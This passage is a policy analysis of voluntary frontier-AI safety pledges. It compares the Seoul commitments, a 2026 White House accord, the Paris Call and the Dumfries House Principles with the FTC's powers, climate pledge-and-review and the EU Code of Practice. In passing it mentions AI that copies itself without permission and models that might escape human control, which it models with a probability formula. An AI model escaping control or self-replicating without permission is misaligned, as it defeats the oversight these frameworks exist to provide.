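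The Call is more demanding than the Seoul text in one respect. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", whereas the Seoul text's coverage of those stages depended partly on how a company read "deploy". But the Call sets no level of risk at which a company must use these mechanisms. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some testing may not have to change anything. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little of them in a country that has no such standards.

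Libnanews (2026) reports that the presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told The Next Web that the Call has no means of enforcement. Mistral AI's case supports this criticism, because the company was able to sign the Call even though in June it had still not published the framework it had promised at Seoul.

King Charles III prompted the third. He had met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, published ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and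 others helped to develop them.

Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles without formally signing them, though LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories. The article adds that royal sources treated the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance as a sign of voluntary support. The principles are more direct than the other two texts on some subjects, calling for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself without permission and attacks on critical systems. But they don't oblige any particular company to do anything by any date, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that their stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

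| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Convened by | British and South Korean governments, at a summit | US president | French president | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation |
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 or 10, depending on the list | Several helped to draft them |
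| Deadline | Framework due by 10 February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed later | None | None |
| Verifier | None | Auditor that the company chooses, and a committee of its board | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | None |
| Stated consequence of a breach | None | None | None | None |

The accord is the only one of the four that requires every company to use an outside auditor. This improves on Seoul, but the auditor's task is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its controls are meant to do, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. None of the four layers obliges a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

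The accord also sets no threshold and does not require companies to withhold a model. A large company can easily keep its promises to hire an auditor and convene a committee, because both cost it very little. The harder promise is still the one in paragraph IV of the Seoul text, and nobody audits whether companies keep it. All six companies in the accord also accepted the Seoul commitments and have published frameworks, so their new auditors could check whether each company had applied its own framework. The accord does not require this.

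### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

American law can penalize a company for breaking a pledge even if the pledge mentions no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive acts in commerce. Under the test the FTC has used since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

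The FTC has applied this ban to voluntary schemes before. The Safe Harbor, for example, was a voluntary set of privacy rules for companies that moved personal data from the EU to the United States. The FTC took action against several companies that falsely claimed to be members.

A company that breaks a promise is usually not fined at first, and may never be. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A company's first broken promise may therefore lead to little more than legal fees and years of supervision, but it makes the next one much more expensive.

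The Cato Institute thinks this power could give the accord some force, because the companies made their commitments in public and the FTC could punish those that break them. It prefers this arrangement to a licensing system, in which the government would have to approve auditors. The argument is plausible, but it is stronger for some promises than for others.

Deception law is strongest against false statements of fact. If a company announces that it has hired an outside auditor and it has not, the FTC would have a specific false claim to challenge. The promise not to release a model above a threshold is harder to enforce, because the company itself judges whether the model is above it. A signatory could also argue that the Seoul commitments were promises to governments and that no customer chose a chatbot because of them. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had repeated the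 promise in its marketing. A company that openly rewrites its policy before acting on the change would probably have deceived nobody, so deception law does little to discourage companies from weakening their policies this way.

According to the Cato Institute, the accord also does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", what happens to a new developer that never signed, or whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action. The institute suggests that courts might treat the accord as an industry standard, and that audits could help them tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. Victims could then use a pledge in a lawsuit even if the FTC did nothing. That would take years of litigation, which would begin only after somebody had been harmed.

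Courts already have grounds for action that don't depend on whether a company signed anything at a summit. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on California's law against computer intrusion, according to Duball, and SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

The FTC's willingness to act is uncertain too. When Trump presented the accord, which Duball calls a stopgap for federal legislation, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, and didn't mention the FTC. He was answering reporters, not giving an instruction, but the president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and they may hesitate to punish companies under an arrangement he described as self-policing.

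The FTC has nonetheless opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, as an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the signing. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. The inquiry could still cover older promises, such as those made at Seoul. It may end in a complaint, a settlement or no action.

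## Is climate diplomacy's pledge-and-review method a good model?

Like AI companies, almost 200 governments have made promises that nobody can enforce. They did so on climate change because few of them would accept limits set by others. Under their method, called pledge and review, each party sets its own target and all the parties review progress together at intervals. The Seoul commitments already include the pledges, since each company writes its own thresholds much as each state writes its own emissions target. They lack the review, and the climate record gives some idea of what adding one would achieve.

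### How the Paris Agreement works

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Its shared goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party chooses and submits its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Some countries promise to cut their total emissions by a given year, and others to cut emissions per unit of economic output.

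Governments then report on their emissions and progress every two years, under common rules that give poorer countries some flexibility. Technical experts check the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. Every five years a "global stocktake" compares the parties' combined efforts with the shared goal, without grading individual countries. Each party also submits a new target every five years, which "will represent a progression" beyond the last. A party may revise its target early, but the treaty provides for this only to raise the target.

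The Paris Agreement legally binds its parties to submit targets, pursue policies aimed at meeting them and report, but not to meet the targets. The committee that deals with non-compliance must be "non-punitive".

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had tried to bind governments to results. Negotiators agreed an emissions limit for each industrialised country, and together the limits amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted them, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and announced its withdrawal in 2011, which spared it the penalty.

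The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol generally met their limits, some by buying credits and several in eastern Europe because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. But they produced a shrinking share of the world's emissions. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a full successor, and many listed voluntary targets instead. The Paris Agreement made self-chosen targets the formal system and attracted 195 parties. The hosts of the Seoul AI summit faced a similar choice, because fewer companies would probably have signed stricter terms.

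### Ten years of results

The most favourable summary is NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025), which concludes that the Paris Agreement works. Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies fell from about 3.6°C in 2015 to about 2.6°C in 2025. That is a large improvement, but nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the agreement. Barrett (2015), an economist at Columbia University, warned in a talk a month before the Paris conference that the world would never have a "counterfactual" to compare it with. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, partly because of climate policy, and their growth has in turn led to more of it.

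The improvement has also stopped. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), collective action has essentially stalled for five years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its own projections in an annual report on the emissions gap, the difference between what countries are on course to emit and what the shared goal allows. IIASA's *new climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) gives UNEP's figures for 2024 and 2025, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives those for 2026. Climate Action Tracker and UNEP use different methods, so it is best to compare each one's projections with its own earlier figures and not with the other's.

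| Projected warming by 2100 | If current policies continue | If countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2025 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Small movements in these figures mean little. Changes of method accounted for 0.1°C of UNEP's improvement in 2025. The outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States had formally left the agreement and UNEP had revised past emissions upwards, one of the report's co-authors told NDTV (*World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, 2026). UNEP also found that overshooting 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C is now unavoidable.

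Governments were late too. Their 2035 targets were due on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris AI summit opened and also the Seoul companies' deadline. Only 13 of the 195 parties had published a target by then, according to Dunne's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025), and the late ones produced 83% of global emissions. The companies did better, since 11 of the 20 eventual signatories had a framework or a draft by about that date. But a national target takes more work than one firm's policy document because it covers a country's power stations, farms and cars. By late 2025, 60 parties had submitted targets, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025). A year later, about two thirds had.

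The new targets are also weak. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, says they would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The pathway that exceeds 1.5°C the least requires a 45% cut. Even if countries also met the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign finance, they would emit 16 billion tonnes too much in 2035. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

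### A gap that closed for the wrong reason

Governments can pledge less than the climate goal requires, and their policies can also fall short of what they pledged. The gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow in UNEP's 2026 report, but Mail & Guardian explains that this was largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies in its calculations. Without that change, governments had made little overall progress in aligning their policies with their pledges.

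A review of AI companies could make the same mistake if it only compared each company's conduct with its current framework. Anthropic's record, for example, would have become easier to defend in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Reviewers would also need to compare each company's conduct with its earlier promises.

Countries can also make their targets easy to meet. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, wrote in a thread on UNEP's report that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track had typically chosen targets much weaker than current trends. Each target must improve on the last, but a country whose emissions are already falling can promise a little more and then do nothing new.

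The climate talks that followed in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended without the political decision that normally sums them up. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed after the first stocktake in 2023 to transition away from them. The United States sent no delegation.

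Negotiators in Antalya also failed to agree on guidance about what features national targets should have, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a bulletin from the advocacy group Third World Network. But under the talks' draft rules, an unfinished item automatically goes onto the next session's agenda. The AI summits have no such rule, so when ministers missed their deadline for proposing shared risk thresholds, the next host did not have to raise the matter again.

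### Does review change what people do?

Laboratory experiments can compare groups that have a review with groups that don't, which isn't possible with the historical record. Experimenters usually use a public goods game. Suppose five players have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who puts in $1 gets back 40 cents of it, so each player does better by keeping the money. If all five put in everything, each ends with $20. If four do so and the fifth puts in nothing, the four end with $16 each and the fifth with $26.

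If the players announce pledges first, the fifth player can promise $10, give nothing and still leave with $26, because the promise costs nothing to make or break. Letting the others comment on the pledge does not change the payoffs either. Barrett described the review process as "cheap talk" in theory, but noted that people in earlier experiments had responded to social approval and disapproval.

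In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg tested pledge and review with a game modelled on the Paris Agreement. Players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups, players could also review one another by expressing approval or disapproval. The review was more likely to affect targets and pledges than actual contributions, and where it did raise average contributions, the effect was relatively small. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should start work on other kinds of agreement as well as implementing Paris.

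If companies respond as these players did, reviewing their safety frameworks would improve the frameworks more than the companies' conduct. That would still help, because regulators and courts could hold companies to stricter published thresholds. But the players were individuals with little at stake, whereas a company may lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model. Companies might therefore be less sensitive to disapproval than the players were, or more sensitive if disapproval led to a law.

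Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, also found in an experiment that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, though they thought it could act as a safeguard. Theory offers some optimism. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), the economist Bård Harstad analyses a game in which each party names its own contribution and the parties must then accept the whole set, a condition the Seoul text does not meet. A party that fears rejection and delay has a reason to consider the others' interests when it pledges. The resulting pledges are still inefficient, meaning that a different set could leave every party better off.

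Experimenters who tested a simplified version of Harstad's game found it made groups more efficient in every setting they tried. They suggest it let people willing to cooperate test their partners without risk. At Seoul, by contrast, no company's framework depended on anyone else's approval. If a company published a strict framework and its rivals' were lax, it could only back out by rewriting its own.

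### The nearest thing to a review for AI

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which leaders agreed in 2023, has a common reporting form, which the Seoul commitments lack. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the form on 7 February 2025. Organisations that develop advanced AI volunteer to answer its questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers and asks participants to update them each year.

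Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. In an analysis published that September, the OECD found that organisations were beginning to adopt common practices for identifying and evaluating risks, such as deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Larger technology companies described more sophisticated measures than smaller organisations did. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside a few large firms.

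The OECD does not verify the answers, so these findings describe what companies say they do. The common form still makes gaps visible, because vague answers appear beside other companies' full ones. The table compares the form with the Paris Agreement and the Seoul commitments.

| | Paris Agreement | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pledges | Nearly every state, and the EU | 16 companies, later 20 | Any developer that volunteers; 20 organisations in the first round |
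| Shared goal | Warming well below 2°C | None with a number; each company defines "intolerable" risk | The actions in the G7 code |
| Unit | Mostly tonnes of greenhouse gas, or figures that analysts can convert to tonnes | None | None; written answers |
| Reports | Every two years, under common rules | Public, in whatever form the company chooses | Yearly, on a common form |
| Who reviews | Technical experts, other governments and a collective stocktake | Nobody | The OECD publishes and analyses, but does not verify |
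| Must targets rise? | Yes, every five years | No; a company may loosen them if it explains why | It sets no targets |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The rule about rising targets would change the Seoul text most. A company could still correct a badly designed threshold, but it would have to show that the new one was at least as strict. Anthropic's third version and OpenAI's clause about rivals would have been hard to defend under this rule. Companies might respond by starting with weak thresholds, as some countries seem to have done with their targets.

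### Tonnes of carbon and AI risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so reviewers can add up national pledges. If country 1 emits e₁ tonnes, country 2 emits e₂ and so on, the total is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

and UNEP can subtract from it what the goal allows. Nobody can do the same with the frameworks, where one company's limit depends on "meaningful" help to novices and another's on the takeover of a corporate network. Computing power is the obvious candidate for a common unit. California's failed bill SB 1047 counted the operations used in training, but that measures the effort that went into a model and not what the model can do. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between laboratories.

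Even with a unit, AI risks would not add up the way emissions do. Suppose four companies each build a model that might escape human control, and that company i's model has a probability pᵢ of doing so in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Suppose one careless company has a 10% risk and three careful ones have a 1% risk each. P is then 12.7%. If the three careful companies halve their risks, P falls only to 11.3%. If the careless company instead cuts its risk to 1%, P falls to 3.9%. The difference is even greater for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model.

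A stocktake like the one under the Paris Agreement would be a poor way to judge AI companies as a group. UNEP can count a large emissions cut by one country as making up for a small one by another, but a strict safety framework at Anthropic does not make up for a weak one at xAI. Reviewers would have to look for the weakest framework among companies with dangerous models, including those that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

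The small number of companies makes their pledges easier to review. Stelling and colleagues could score all twelve frameworks with a handful of researchers, whereas reviewing the emissions of nearly 200 countries takes teams of experts and years of work. A dozen companies can also watch one another more closely than nearly 200 governments can. But one company's departure matters more than one country's. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets added only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming, though the United States is the world's second-largest emitter. One AI company that abandoned its safeguards could undo much of what the others had achieved.

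### Who wants the method for AI

The governments at Seoul came closer to the full pledge-and-review method than they have since. They planned to compare the frameworks at the next summit and propose common thresholds, but did neither. Reviewers in Geneva could examine the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi, but it would contain no information about dangerous capabilities.

Other proposals for AI borrow different parts of climate diplomacy. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science body, the IPCC. Bengio's report for the summits now does some of that work. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on general aims and negotiate the details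 later. A treaty of this kind came before both Kyoto and Paris.

The main alternative is the nuclear model, with common limits and international inspectors. It appeals to people who think self-set targets are too weak for a technology this dangerous. OpenAI's December proposal for shared limits on capability is also closer to the Kyoto Protocol than to the Paris Agreement. Altman and Brockman could have learned from a regular review what standards their rivals had set, but not whether the rivals were meeting them.

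### How long a mistake lasts

The strongest argument against copying the Paris timetable is that it assumes there will be time to correct mistakes. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The harm is serious and partly irreversible, but it builds up gradually, and governments that set weak targets in one round can see the result before the next.

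AI companies may not get such a warning. OpenAI's models went from a High to a Critical cybersecurity rating in seven months. A review every five years could have missed both ratings, and even the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits would have been too long. Anthropic's schedule of a risk report every three to six months fits the pace of development better.

It may be better to start reviews at points in a model's development than on fixed dates. A review could begin whenever a company trains a model well beyond its last one, or when a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. Reviewers would then see the evidence while the company could still hold the model back. But the company would have to tell outsiders about an unreleased product. The Paris Agreement requires no comparable disclosure, because a country's emissions can mostly be calculated from the fuel it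 burns.

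## How did the summit pledges enter the EU Code of Practice?

The EU AI Act already requires companies that sell their most capable models in Europe to notify the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, sometimes while training is still under way. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Much of the Code resembles the Seoul commitments, including its call for a safety framework, thresholds and a rule for when not to proceed. These ideas may not have come from Seoul, because three companies had frameworks before they signed there and the Code's drafters also consulted companies directly.

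### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The article, reprinted in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), does not mention safety frameworks, thresholds or stopping. A recital, which explains the Act but has no binding force of its own, comes closest by giving "risk-management policies" as an example of what developers could do.

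Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. The AI Office must encourage these codes, "taking into account international approaches", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*. Companies may rely on an adopted code to show that they meet their duties, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The Code is not law, and a company that refuses to sign it has to show compliance another way. Fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest defence but has not necessarily broken the Act. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, CSIS expects the Code to serve only until technical standards are ready.

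The Seoul commitments cannot have shaped Article 55, because the European Parliament had approved the Act two months before the companies signed. The Bletchley summit might have. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and governments and the EU had used the same phrase in the Bletchley Declaration about a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. But the phrase is a natural way to describe the frontier, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

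### The two texts compared

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risks, and the table compares it with the Seoul text. The table's numbers refer to the Code's "measures" and appendices, as they appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | Left to the company |
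|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Write a "state-of-the-art" one, finish it at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy (1.1–1.4) | Most of the content |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, in figures or in words (II) | Set "measurable" risk tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached, and add a safety margin (4.1) | Where each tier lies and how wide the margin is |
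| Testing | Before deployment, and earlier "as appropriate" (I) | Lighter tests at set points throughout, and a full assessment before release (1.2) | The choice of points |
| Safeguards | "Articulate" how to choose and apply them (III) | Put them in place, make them robust against attack, and meet listed security aims (5.1, 6.2) | Which safeguards to use |
| Decision to proceed | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds (IV) | Develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary" (4.2) | The judgement that risks are acceptable |
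| Outside evaluation | Consider results "as appropriate" (I); explain outsiders' role, "if at all" (VIII) | Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | The choice of evaluator |
| Updates | Approaches may "evolve" if the company explains why in public | Review at least every 12 months; log each change and the reason for it (1.3) | The new content, which needs no outside approval |
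| Openness | Public, with exceptions (VII) | Publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (10.2) | Whether a summary is necessary |

The thresholds changed most. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" is hard to call measurable unless the company attaches a test to it. Companies must also keep at least one tier that their model has not reached, so they cannot run out of thresholds. Google DeepMind, whose framework had a single level for help with weapons, would need a second one once a model reached the first.

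The Code also settles some questions that the Seoul text left open. It uses the word "appropriate" as often as the Seoul text does, but its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the AI Office can dispute a company's reading. The Code covers a company's own use of its model, and under EU law a model is on the market once a company supplies it commercially, even free of charge. Under that rule, Google would have found it hard to argue that its free "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet a release.

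The Code is weaker than the Seoul text on public disclosure. Companies must show their full framework to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. A journalist comparing two companies' thresholds might therefore have to rely on the older, voluntary Seoul pledge.

### Duties with no equivalent at Seoul

The largest addition is the Safety and Security Model Report. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report must include the results of relevant tests and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

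This gives officials no chance to stop a release. They learn early that a large model exists, because Article 52 of the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold. But the evidence about its risks may reach them only on the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. The Code's first draft was stricter. It would have required companies to send their reports before making the decisions the reports concerned, and to state when, if ever, a decision needed outside authorisation.

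The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported within five days. The Seoul text does not require companies to report incidents to anyone.

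The Code also strengthens the role of outside evaluators. A company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

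### What companies still decide

The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The invented companies Alder and Birch, which set their cyberattack thresholds at 30% and 60% of simulated networks, could both sign it and keep those figures. But Birch would have to justify its 60% to the AI Office, show that it had left a margin for error, and report results that officials could check. If officials found the justification weak, they could ask for more evidence or test the model themselves. Birch's freedom to set its own threshold would then depend on how willing the AI Office was to challenge it.

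It is also unclear how far a company can justify a risk by pointing to its rivals. The Code's competitor clause is narrower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It exempts a model from the security commitments only if people can already download a more capable model. But companies may consider the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse risk, and they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic has signed the Code, but nobody has yet tested in public whether the Code allows it to accept a risk because of its rivals.

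### Did the ideas come from Seoul or from the companies?

The final safety chapter does not name the Seoul commitments. It refers to "international approaches" and mentions one product of the summit series, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as a possible source of information about risks. The introductions to all three drafts cite standards from AI safety institutes or standards bodies, not the companies' pledge, as the example of an international approach.

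The strongest textual evidence that the Seoul pledges shaped the Code is in its first draft, from November 2024, which required companies to define at least one tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". At Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The three older company frameworks used other labels. Anthropic had safety levels, OpenAI rated risks from Low to Critical, and Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels. The wording therefore points to Seoul, although regulators in other industries had long spoken of tolerable risk. The wording had changed by the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which required companies to keep risks "within acceptable levels", and the final text also uses "acceptable".

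Some of the drafters knew the summits well. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been lead writer of Bengio's report for the summits, and another, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the British AI Safety Institute. Tech Monitor (2024) reported that Bengio had called the Seoul commitments "an important step forward" towards international governance. This shows that he approved of them, but it doesn't show that he used them as a template.

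The evidence for direct company influence is at least as good. The first draft suggested testing a model at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods). Anthropic's 2023 policy had used the same interval, while the Seoul text specifies no interval. In the first draft, the chairs' list of acknowledged sources included the experience of the working groups' members, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added "industry best practice" and the experience of the companies that provide models. Those companies had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the written consultations open to everyone, which drew more than 300 responses to each of the first two drafts.

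The drafters departed from the companies' own frameworks in places, though. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but the Code requires every signatory of its safety chapter to assess harmful manipulation, along with three other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, but two months later the Code listed insiders among the threats that companies must guard against. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination as a risk, but the final list omits it.

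The Seoul pledges probably made it easier to require safety frameworks, but they were not essential. By November 2024 sixteen companies had promised to write one, so they could hardly call the idea unreasonable. Without the pledges, the drafters would still have had three published frameworks and the recital about risk-management policies to work from. The Code now also influences how frameworks are written. In November 2025 METR (2025) updated an example safety framework that it had based mainly on the Code and secondarily on its own study of what company policies have in common.

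### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list, dated 1 August 2025, named 26 organisations that had accepted the whole Code. They included eight of the original sixteen Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, however, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe, and he objected to possible departures from EU copyright law and to rules that might expose trade secrets.

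xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The part it accepted is the part closest to its Seoul promise.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta can't have objected to safety frameworks as such, because METR counts its own among the six most complete. Copyright can't have been its only objection either, since it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Article 55 still applied to Meta, and the Commission warned that companies that didn't sign might receive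 more requests for information.

The other six Seoul signatories were not on the list: G42, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. No Chinese company had signed the code. Some of the six may have had no model on the European market large enough to fall under Article 55.

### Enforcement by December 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

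Even that may be too little for some developers. In the earlier example, Alder would have lost $300 million by delaying a model to make it safe. If its turnover were $5 billion, the largest fine would be $150 million, so it would do better to release the model and pay, even if it was sure to be caught. The power to restrict or recall a model matters more in such a case. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

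The AI Office has also opened channels for reporting developers, which the Seoul commitments lack. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build products on another firm's model can complain if they suspect that the firm has broken its duties. But the general complaints form excludes the duties of model developers under Articles 53 to 55, so a campaign group could not use it to complain that a company had broken its safety framework.

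The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model developers.

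Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The rest went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

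When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

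When the chairs finished the Code's safety chapter, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

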